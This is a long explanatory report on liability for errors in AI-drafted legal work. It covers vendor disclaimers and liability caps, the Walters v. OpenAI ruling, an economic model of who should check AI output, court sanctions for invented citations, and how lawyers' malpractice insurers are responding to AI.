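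The edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland preserves consumers' statutory rights on quality. Otherwise, it caps liability at six months' payments or €100, whichever is greater. It also forbids business use, so a European design firm would breach the terms by using the service to draft a client agreement.

The directive does not protect businesses, but some national laws do. German courts also review standard terms in contracts between companies. China's Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably reduce the liability of the party that supplied them.

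### Limits in the United States

American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses. They can refuse if a term is unconscionable, which generally requires both an unfair process, such as a hidden term or no chance to negotiate, and an unfair result. In California, strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. A click-through form provides some evidence of an unfair process. An unfair result is harder to prove, because a supplier that charges $20 a month cannot easily insure every user's business deals.

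Gross negligence is a firmer limit on disclaimers and liability caps in many states. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) involved a disabled girl who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that the release could not cover gross negligence, which it described as an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the same court held that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury either. New York's highest court ruled in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) that a grossly negligent party cannot rely on a clause limiting damages to a nominal sum, and $100 seems to be nominal.

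Google's terms expressly leave liability for gross negligence unlimited. Selling a model that occasionally drafts the wrong cap would probably not be gross negligence. The design firm would have a better argument if the supplier had received repeated reports of the same error and kept advertising the model for contracts.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. It accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. When he gave it a link, it first replied that it could not open links, then produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl, who had a copy of the real complaint, found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was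 false and never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had warned him about errors and ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warn users, and he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

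The first ground applies only partly to someone who relied on legal advice. Defamation depends on how a reader would understand a statement about somebody else, while negligent misstatement depends on whether the claimant reasonably relied on the statement. A warning is relevant to both. But Riehl had the source document and did not believe the output, whereas the design firm believed its draft and had no correct version to compare it with. A tenant who asks about an eviction notice may also have no practical way to check the answer, even if warned to do so.

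The second ground is more useful to developers, because the firm would likewise need evidence of a precaution that a careful company would have taken, such as comparing each draft with the customer's instructions. The third does not help developers against a firm that has lost $360,000. The decision comes from a county trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

### When advertising undoes a disclaimer

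A specific promise can override a general disclaimer. In *J Evans v Andrea Merzario* (1976), a freight company assured an English importer that its containers would travel below deck. One travelled on deck and fell into the sea. The company's printed conditions let it choose how to ship goods and limited its liability, but the Court of Appeal held that the company could not rely on them to escape its assurance.

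American sales law takes a similar approach to express warranties. If a seller's promise and its disclaimer cannot reasonably be reconciled, the promise prevails. But these rules were written for goods, and a final written contract may prevent the buyer from relying on earlier statements. Regulators care less about the contract's wording, as the Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay showed, and a company cannot rely on fine print to correct a misleading headline claim.

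Vague praise for a product rarely undermines the provider's terms. Kanchwala (2025), in *No Change in Our Terms*, quotes Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, who called ChatGPT "a great resource to help people understand legal and health information". Singhal also said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice, so his praise does little to undermine OpenAI's terms.

A claim about accuracy is riskier for a supplier. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its AI research tool. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that the tool hallucinated in more than 17% of test queries. LexisNexis could respond that it had promised only that the linked citations were real, whereas the researchers also counted answers that misdescribed real cases. A customer who had relied on the advertisement would then have to show that it promised more.

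If the contract service had advertised that its clauses "cap all liability", the firm could use the advertisement to prove a breach, but a valid cap on damages would still limit how much the firm recovered. In England, a term that limits liability for misrepresentation must be reasonable, and no term can protect a company from liability for its own fraud.

### Do warnings change what people do?

There is little direct evidence on whether warnings make people rely less on AI legal advice. Warnings in the terms probably have almost no effect, because hardly anyone reads them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

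The closest experiments on legal advice tested the effect of labeling its source. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with 288 people in total, using advice written by lawyers and by a language model. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 people to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test or estimate numbers from images. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw uncertain passages highlighted or had to work out the AI's answer from its reasoning. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better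 at judging when to follow the AI. The logic questions required no knowledge of law.

The wording of a warning seems to matter. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the AI less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

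If the same is true of legal drafting, a note such as "I'm not sure this covers direct loss" beside the clause would have helped the design firm more than a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. But the model could add such a note only where it detected its own uncertainty, so errors it made confidently would go unmarked.

### What business customers negotiate

Standard business terms are not much more generous than consumer terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude lost profits and cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees. They also require business customers to tell their users not to rely on "factual assertions" in the output without checking them. A badly drafted liability cap is not a factual assertion, so a contract service could give that warning without alerting the design firm to the flaw.

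In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but not that their output will be accurate. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against outside claims related to applications they build on its models, and the agreement's liability cap does not limit that obligation. If the design firm sued OpenAI over a clause from such an application, the contract service could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, but could normally recover no more than a year's fees on its own claims against OpenAI.

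Developers also indemnify customers, but mostly against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. These indemnities would not cover a customer harmed by an AI-drafted clause that was valid but capped the wrong loss.

*Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that corporations may negotiate stronger protection than users of free tools receive. Default terms still favour vendors. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In the sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81% of software vendors generally. Only 17% of the AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary online software contracts. Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

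Negotiations are different when a vendor uses AI to produce work for a customer instead of just selling access to a tool. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* describes customers who want the vendor to take responsibility for its work however it was produced, and vendors who object that the customer's own data or instructions may have caused the error. Customers ask for accuracy standards, testing and mandatory human review at set points, while vendors try to avoid guaranteeing a result.

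The law firm suggests a compromise based on who controlled the cause of the loss. The vendor would be responsible for producing work that meets the agreed specification, using approved tools and proper tests. The customer would be responsible for the information it supplied, for later changes and for skipping any review it had agreed to do. Ordinary defects would fall under the general cap, with separate or higher caps for risks such as leaks of confidential data.

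On those terms, the contract service would be responsible for the design firm's clause, because the firm gave the right instruction and the service didn't follow it. The service could avoid liability if the firm had agreed to have a lawyer review the contract and then signed without doing so. Even if the service were liable, a customer that pays $60,000 a year in fees would need a cap of at least six times that amount to recover a $360,000 loss in full.

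Morgan Lewis also suggests first giving the vendor a chance to correct or redo defective work. For a contract, this helps only if someone finds the mistake before the other side signs.

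## Whether liability leads people to check the output

Whoever expects to pay for an error has a reason to prevent it. A user can check the draft, and a developer can build a more accurate model. Most liability rules give one of them a strong reason to prevent errors and the other a weak one.

### How much care is worth taking

The best-known test of carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee who should have been on board was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is careless if B is less than the expected loss, P × L, or more exactly, less than the part of that loss the precaution would prevent.

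Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI drafts the design firm's cap wrongly, and a 5% chance that the firm later commits a breach serious enough for the mistake to matter. The expected loss is 0.5% of $360,000, or $1,800. A lawyer's review that catches 80% of such mistakes would reduce that loss by $1,440. Under Hand's test, the firm should pay $500 for that review but not $2,000, unless the lawyer would probably find other mistakes too.

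Judges rarely have numbers like these, and English courts weigh the same factors without a formula, but judges still need some idea of how likely an error was. In early cases about invented citations, lawyers often said they had not known that AI could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch, and that ethics guidance since 2024 has made ignorance a weak excuse.

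### A model with two ways to prevent a loss

Hand's test is harder to apply when two parties could each have prevented the loss. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses that situation with an economic model of an expert who uses an AI and the developer who sells it.

The expert, such as a lawyer, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option gives the expert a benefit V. With probability q it turns out badly, in which case someone else loses H and the expert loses d in reputation.

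Before choosing, the expert can buy a recommendation from the AI. The recommendation rests on sound information and is right with probability p, the AI's accuracy. Otherwise it is a hallucination and is right only half the time. An AI with an accuracy of 0.8 is therefore right 90% of the time. The expert can check the recommendation at a cost k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.

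The developer can spend money to raise accuracy above a publicly known starting level, but buyers cannot see whether it has done so.

Under operator liability, the expert pays for the harm that errors cause. The expert has the right incentive to check the output, because all the costs and benefits of checking fall on the expert. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see and the developer does not pay for the errors.

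Under developer liability, the developer pays for the harm when the expert follows a bad recommendation. The developer therefore invests in accuracy, but less than is ideal, because it ignores the extra benefit to the expert. The expert usually checks the output too little.

### One case in numbers

Suppose a lawyer is deciding whether to recommend a deal, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The lawyer gains 10 (V) by recommending it. There is a 30% chance (q) that the deal is bad, in which case the client loses 100 (H) and the lawyer loses 5 (d) in reputation. A check costs 1 (k) and catches 80% (m) of hallucinations.

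Without AI, a lawyer who had to compensate the client would not recommend the deal, because the expected cost of 0.3 × 105 = 31.5 is more than the benefit of 10.

Suppose an AI with an accuracy of 0.8 favours the deal. About 15% of its favourable recommendations are hallucinations, and checking would expose four-fifths of those, or 12% of all favourable recommendations. Each hallucination exposed saves the lawyer from a deal with an expected net cost of 21.5 (31.5 − 10). A check therefore saves about 2.6 on average (12% of 21.5) and costs 1, so by Hand's test the lawyer should make it.

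Checking is worthwhile only within a range of accuracy. If A stands for the 21.5, the paper's formulas give these limits:

- lower limit: [(1 − m)A + k] ÷ [(1 − m)A + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)] = 5.3 ÷ 17.9 ≈ 0.30
- upper limit: [mA − k] ÷ [mA − k + 2(1 − q)k] = 16.2 ÷ 17.6 ≈ 0.92

Below 0.30, the lawyer turns the deal down without checking. Between about 0.23 and 0.30, a recommendation that passed the check would be worth following, but the gain would not cover the cost of checking. Below 0.23, even a recommendation that passed would be too risky to follow. Above 0.92, hallucinations are so rare that checking costs more than it saves, so the lawyer follows the AI without checking.

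If the developer has to compensate the client, this lawyer never checks. Even after finding a hallucination, the lawyer would go ahead, expecting to lose only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in reputation against a benefit of 10, so checking would not change the decision. At an accuracy of 0.8, about 4.5% of favourable recommendations end in harm when the lawyer doesn't check, compared with 0.9% when the lawyer does.

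Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the model. Each added percentage point of accuracy saves it $150 every time a lawyer uses the AI. If the lawyer pays for the harm instead, the improvement saves the developer nothing.

Which liability rule is better depends on how accurate the AI already is. At an accuracy of 0.8, the lawyer and the developer can expect a combined gain of 4.5 per use if the lawyer is liable and checks the output, but only 3.5 if the developer is liable and nobody checks. Developer liability matches the higher gain only if it leads the developer to raise accuracy to about 0.86, before counting the cost of the improvement. At 0.95, the lawyer would not check under either rule, so making the lawyer liable no longer has an advantage, and only developer liability leads to further improvement.

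### Exceptions, and a rule that rewards checking

Concern for their reputation can make experts careful even when the developer is liable. If the lawyer's reputational loss from a bad deal were 40 instead of 5, the lawyer would check the output of an AI with an accuracy between 0.1 and 0.3, even though the developer would pay for the loss. De Chiara and colleagues consider this too much checking, because a lawyer who bore the whole loss would turn the deal down instead. In other cases, experts who care about their reputation don't use the AI because they know they wouldn't check its output.

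Skilled checkers can also make the AI worse, because they give its developer less reason to improve it. If a developer has to pay for the harm its AI causes, an extra percentage point of accuracy would save it $150 per use when nobody checks the output, but only $30 when it expects the lawyer to catch 80% of hallucinations.

A third rule, conditional liability, makes the developer pay if the expert checked the output and the expert pay otherwise. It resembles the contract compromise Morgan Lewis suggests, in which a customer is responsible for skipping a review it agreed to do. Under this rule, the lawyer in the example would check the output whenever the model's accuracy is 0.94 or lower. The lawyer would check slightly too often, but the developer would also have a reason to improve the model.

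The conditional rule works well only if a court can find out what the check revealed. If a court can see only that the lawyer ran a check, the lawyer will run one at any accuracy up to 0.95 to shift liability to the developer, and will recommend the deal even after finding a hallucination. Once accuracy is high enough that nobody checks, the developer no longer expects to pay, so it stops investing.

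### What a disclaimer does in the model

A vendor's disclaimer creates operator liability by contract. De Chiara and colleagues' model mainly concerns harm to third parties, but they note that a user who bears the entire loss behaves like one who must pay compensation for it. The design firm is in that position if the supplier's terms leave it with nearly all of its $360,000 loss. The firm then has a strong reason to check its cap, while the developer has little financial reason to improve how its AI drafts caps.

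On this reasoning, disclaimers are useful while an AI's output needs checking and its users can check it, but become harmful once the AI is good enough that users reasonably stop checking. Whether this applies to AI drafting depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that buyers cannot see accuracy. If they could, developers could charge more for better models, and the paper finds that operator liability would then give everyone the right incentives. Public rankings of legal AI now make accuracy partly visible, but an average score can hide where and how a system fails. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested how well AI systems read 510 contracts. The overall error rate was about 52%, but within a single model the rates differed by 38 to 40 percentage points between claims about obligations or numbers and claims about dates. Two systems with the same average could also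 make opposite errors, one leaving things out and the other inventing them.

Vendors' claims are not a reliable substitute for checking the output. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin found most of the vendors he tracked had made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

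The model also assumes that users can pay for the harm. If the lawyer in the example could pay only 20 of the client's 100, the expected cost of a bad deal would fall to 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, less than the benefit of 10, so the lawyer would recommend the deal without checking. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, whose earlier work the model builds on, suggest making the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot.

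Users must also be able to recognise a mistake. If a check costs 1 but has less than about a 15% chance of exposing a hallucination, it is not worthwhile at any level of accuracy. A design firm that does not know the difference between direct and indirect loss may well be below a 15% chance if it reads the clause itself. A disclaimer then moves the loss to the firm without producing a useful check. The firm could hire a lawyer, who would be more likely to find a mistake but would also make the check more expensive.

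Real checks raise false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, run as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors. It needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Newer models may do better, but someone has to investigate each false alarm, which adds to the cost of checking.

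### Sanctions for invented citations

Court filings are the best evidence of how people respond to penalties for unchecked AI work. The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. He fined them and their firm $5,000.

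Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate UK tracker had reached 76 confirmed or suspected cases in September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026).

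Most of the American entries in Charlotin's list involve people without a lawyer. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These counts are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

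Penalties range widely. The largest in the American data is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had submitted 23 invented citations and eight invented quotations, according to Smyth (2026), in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario C$31,150 in costs. An expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

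Most lawyers pay far less. Only 158 of the 587 American entries include a payment of more than a dollar, and Vaquill puts the median payment at $3,000. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, courts notice half of the invented cases, and a lawyer who is caught has a 27% chance of paying $3,000. A lawyer who skips the check can then expect to pay about $40, which is less than an hour of checking costs.

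That sum leaves out most of the deterrent. A lawyer can lose clients after a judge's published criticism, and 116 of the entries record a professional sanction. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. In the model, lost clients and professional sanctions are part of d, the damage to reputation, and they can matter more than the fine.

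The appeals court added that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. Such leniency encourages people to admit mistakes, which limits the damage, but it also slightly weakens the incentive to check the output.

### Repeat offenders and large firms

Being caught citing fake cases does not always lead lawyers to check the output. The lawyer whose client lost an appeal in the Alabama case *Ibach v. Stewart* had already promised it would not happen again, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In another case, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation corrected a brief that cited fake cases, and the new version contained more of them, according to Masnick's *ai hallucinations*.

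In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer admitted that he had revised a brief with AI and not verified its citations. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, explains that the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalise the firm.

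Larger firms have made similar mistakes, although they can afford both legal databases and junior staff to use them. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance case, two firms, including the international firm K&L Gates, had to pay about $31,100. The retired judge overseeing the dispute had found their brief persuasive until he looked up the decisions it cited and discovered that some did not exist. freeCodeCamp, a website for programmers, reports that opposing lawyers found more than 40 false citations in an urgent April 2026 brief from S&C, a law firm that advises OpenAI.

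These firms could afford a penalty, had the skill to check the output and had a reputation to lose, so under the model they should have checked. The likely explanation is that the person who used the AI did not bear most of the consequences. Damage to a firm's reputation falls on its partners, and a tired associate mainly wants to finish the brief.

### How well people catch mistakes

Experiments suggest that people check more when they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes caused by relying on the aid.

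*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports that owners and staff of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria said they checked AI output when they had to answer for it to someone outside the business, not just because they distrusted it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a study of service workers whose main reason for not checking was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

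People may also check more after encountering an error. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India. Those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. The survey relied on self-reports, and students who were already careful may simply have found more invented citations.

Greater accuracy leads people to check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess job applications with AI help. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one. In the model, experts also stop checking as accuracy rises, but only when it is sensible to do so, whereas these recruiters seem to have stopped too early.

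Even people who check may miss the more important errors. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to spot than false citations. One described research tools that cited real cases for principles the cases did not support. To find that kind of error, a lawyer has to read the decision, not just confirm that it exists.

### Why a bad clause can stay hidden

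An invented citation is easy to check, and the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check it. The mistake often comes out within weeks, in a public file that names the person responsible.

The opponent's motive to expose false citations seems to matter. Scientific citations are as easy to verify as legal ones, but no opposing party gains by exposing a false one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references and estimated that scientific papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented ones. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

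A contract has even less protection against errors. The design firm's client has read the cap, but the mistake favours the client. If the firm does the job well, nobody has a reason to examine the clause. If the firm breaches the contract five years later, the person who approved the draft may have left, and everyone else may have forgotten that an AI wrote it.

The delay weakens deterrence in two ways. A lawyer who expects mistakes to surface rarely, and only years later, has less to fear than one who expects a judge to find them next month. The lawyer also gets no feedback. After a hundred unchecked contracts without a complaint, a lawyer can easily conclude that the AI drafts well, but the same record would be likely if one contract in ten had a defective cap and few clients ever needed the cap.

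### Whether deterrence is working

Recent figures offer some support for the view that liability leads lawyers to check AI output. Robert reports that Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by 23 November. Meanwhile, more lawyers have been using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing and fake citations are falling, lawyers are either checking more or using better tools. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

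The decline may be smaller than it looks, because cases reach the database late. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. About a quarter of the older cases were therefore added later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

Charlotin also attributes the fall mainly to better AI rather than fear of sanctions. The earlier history supports him. *Mata* made news around the world in 2023, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called that hope naive. Cases involving American lawyers rose nearly fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, after courts had started imposing penalties. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number was still growing each year despite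 predictions that sanctions would deter people.

Sanctions may have had an effect even if the number of cases is rising, since there might have been even more without them. A better test would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Better models help both groups, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If sanctions are working, errors should fall faster among lawyers, after allowing for how much each group uses AI.

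The evidence that people check when someone is likely to catch their mistakes is stronger than the evidence that larger fines make them check. That is discouraging for contracts, where an error is unlikely to come to light soon. Sanctions may even draw attention away from contracts, because a lawyer with an hour to spare will sensibly spend it on citations a judge might look up rather than on a clause that nobody may read again.

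Making checks cheaper could do more to encourage checking than raising penalties. If a check in the worked example cost $100 instead of $1,000, a lawyer who bore the loss would keep checking until accuracy reached 0.99, rather than 0.92. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records, as Hicks explains. A contract service could similarly show the customer's instruction next to the finished clause and state what the customer would owe after a $400,000 loss. The design firm could then have seen that $400,000 was the wrong answer without knowing what indirect loss meant.

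## Insurance and guarantees

If the design firm wins its claim against the lawyer who approved its cap, the lawyer's insurer will probably pay most of the award. For example, if the award is $360,000 and the policy has an excess (a deductible, in American usage) of $20,000 on each claim, the lawyer pays $20,000 and the insurer pays $340,000. The insurer's money comes from the premiums of all the law firms it covers, and those firms recover the premiums through their fees, so clients whose own contracts were sound end up paying most of the award.

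An insurer that has paid out can usually take over the lawyer's right to claim from someone else, such as the vendor of an AI tool. But it gets no better rights than the lawyer had, so a liability cap in the vendor's terms also limits what the insurer can recover.

The design firm may also have its own professional insurance. If it broke its contract through careless design work, that policy might pay the client, and the insurer, not the firm, would then pay the extra amount owed because the cap was missing.

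### Why an insured lawyer may check less

Insurance protects clients when a lawyer cannot pay for a mistake, but it also gives the lawyer less reason to check the AI's work. In the earlier worked example, a lawyer who had to pay for the client's whole $100,000 loss would spend $1,000 on checking the recommendation of an AI with an accuracy of 0.8. By the same formulas, an insured lawyer would pay for that check only if the excess, plus any later rise in premiums, came to about $56,000 or more. With an excess of $20,000 and no rise in premiums, the lawyer would not check.

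The insurer would prefer the lawyer to check. If the lawyer also dropped the deal whenever the check exposed a hallucination, the insurer would save about $2,900 for each deal the AI recommended. It could easily afford a discount that covered the $1,000, but only if it could tell which lawyers checked and acted on what they found.

### Which policies cover a bad contract

General liability insurance covers harms such as a customer's broken leg or a fire in a neighbour's shop. Professional liability insurance covers the financial loss that careless work causes a client. It is called malpractice insurance for American lawyers, professional indemnity insurance in England, and errors and omissions (E&O) insurance in many other trades.

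The best-known AI exclusions apply to general liability policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms used by many American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy section on products and finished work.

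A badly drafted liability cap causes none of these harms. General policies hardly covered such a loss before 2026, so the new forms remove almost no coverage that the design firm had. They matter more to a business whose chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous advice. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that a Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them.

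The insurer W.R. Berkley went much further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion intended for several kinds of policy, including E&O. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which removes cover for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". The exclusion specifically lists AI-generated content, chatbot promises, and a policyholder's failure to detect material that someone else produced with AI.

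A lawyer whose policy has this exclusion could lose cover without using AI. The design firm's lawyer only reviewed a draft, but the contract service had used AI to write it, and the claim arises from that draft. Another lawyer could lose cover by missing a harmful clause that the other side's AI had written.

The exclusion also defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth expect disputes, because the people who sell policies, handle claims and decide cases mostly do not know how a particular system works. American courts usually read an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. This rule may help a lawyer whose search engine used some machine learning, but a language model used to draft a contract clearly meets the definition.

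Such exclusions are still uncommon for lawyers. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026 that most E&O policies did not mention AI, though brokers had seen some sweeping exclusions on lawyers' policies and expected more. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, the broker Sean Burke says the vast majority of law firm policies have no express AI exclusion.

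An insurer may refuse to pay for AI errors even if the policy doesn't mention AI. Burke thinks an insurer could argue that a brief full of unchecked, invented cases was not a legal service. Bassingthwaighte, risk manager at the malpractice insurer ALPS, makes a similar point in *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*. If a lawyer blindly accepts an AI's output, the insurer could argue that the lawyer provided no professional service, or that the decision not to check triggers the exclusion for intentional acts.

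This argument would give lawyers a strong reason to check AI drafts, but it fits badly with the purpose of malpractice insurance, which is to pay when lawyers are careless. A lawyer who approves a junior colleague's contract without reading it is negligent in an ordinary, insurable way. If insurance did not cover the same failure with an AI's contract, clients of the least careful lawyers would be the most likely to find that nobody could pay them.

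### What malpractice insurers report

The main American evidence on claims is an annual survey by the insurance broker EPIC. The 2026 edition surveyed senior claims executives at 13 insurers, which together cover more than 80% of the Am Law 200, the country's highest-earning law firms. Seven of the 13 said that AI-related claims had increased over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, said that underwriters in earlier surveys had worried about AI but had not seen claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

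The figure counts insurers, not claims, so an insurer whose AI claims rose from none to one counts the same as one whose claims rose from ten to a hundred. The published summaries also do not define an AI-related claim or separate bad contracts from invented citations. Because these insurers cover many very large firms, the results may have little bearing on lawyers who work alone. They do suggest that there are no reported malpractice judgments over AI errors partly because claims settle or have not yet reached a court.

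The survey's other results are a reason to worry about contracts and wills. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that 77% of the insurers put trusts and estates among the three areas that produce the most claims. The insurers also reported 15 claims of $100 million or more, only one of which appears to have come from litigation. The largest losses come from transactions, although nearly all the publicity about lawyers' AI errors has come from court filings.

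Insurers elsewhere have seen less trouble from AI. LAWPRO (2026), which insures lawyers in Ontario, found that its 2025 claims still came mainly from "human" errors, such as inadequate investigation. In England, a broker at Howden told the Law Gazette in late summer 2026 that there had been no significant AI-related claims so far. However, claims over drafting errors tend to reach insurers late.

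### Do insurers' questions regulate law firms?

Insurers can influence how lawyers work by asking about it before setting a price. One English firm owner told the Law Gazette that the renewal form included questions about the firm's AI policies, its risk plans and what its staff were doing with AI. Marc Rowson, of the broker Lockton, said insurers wanted to know about accuracy, data security and precautions, including where a human verifies the work.

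These questions can work as private regulation only if the answers reflect what lawyers do and affect what they pay. So far the answers seem to do little of either. Rowson said the real question was whether a firm had a risk policy at all, and Burke calls the American version largely a "check-the-box" exercise. A written policy is weak evidence that lawyers check their work, since the firm in *Leiske v. Kidd* had one too.

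Competition also limits how much insurers can demand of law firms. Lockton's *Solicitors' Professional Indemnity Insurance Market Report* (2026) reports that insurers in England are offering more cover than firms want to buy. The cost of basic cover fell by an average of 11% as a share of firms' income in 2025/26, according to the Law Gazette. A firm that dislikes one insurer's questions can probably find another insurer. Many firms have also bought 18-month policies, which delay any penalty for bad practice.

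Burke expects that within 12 to 18 months, American firms without documented procedures will no longer get the best terms. Insurers could have more effect by asking for a sample of checked contracts, with a record of what the reviewer compared and changed. Assessing the sample would cost more than assessing a form, and for a small firm the cost might exceed the saving in claims.

### Compulsory cover in England

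Solicitors' clients in England are much better protected than these market trends suggest. The SRA requires firms to carry insurance that covers civil liability from their legal work, and the insurer cannot refuse to pay because the firm lied on its application or broke a policy condition. If the firm fails to pay its excess within 30 days, the client can require the insurer to pay it.

If a firm falsely told its insurer that a solicitor checked every AI draft, the insurer would still pay the client. It could then seek reimbursement, as far as was fair, from anyone who knowingly or recklessly made or condoned the false statement.

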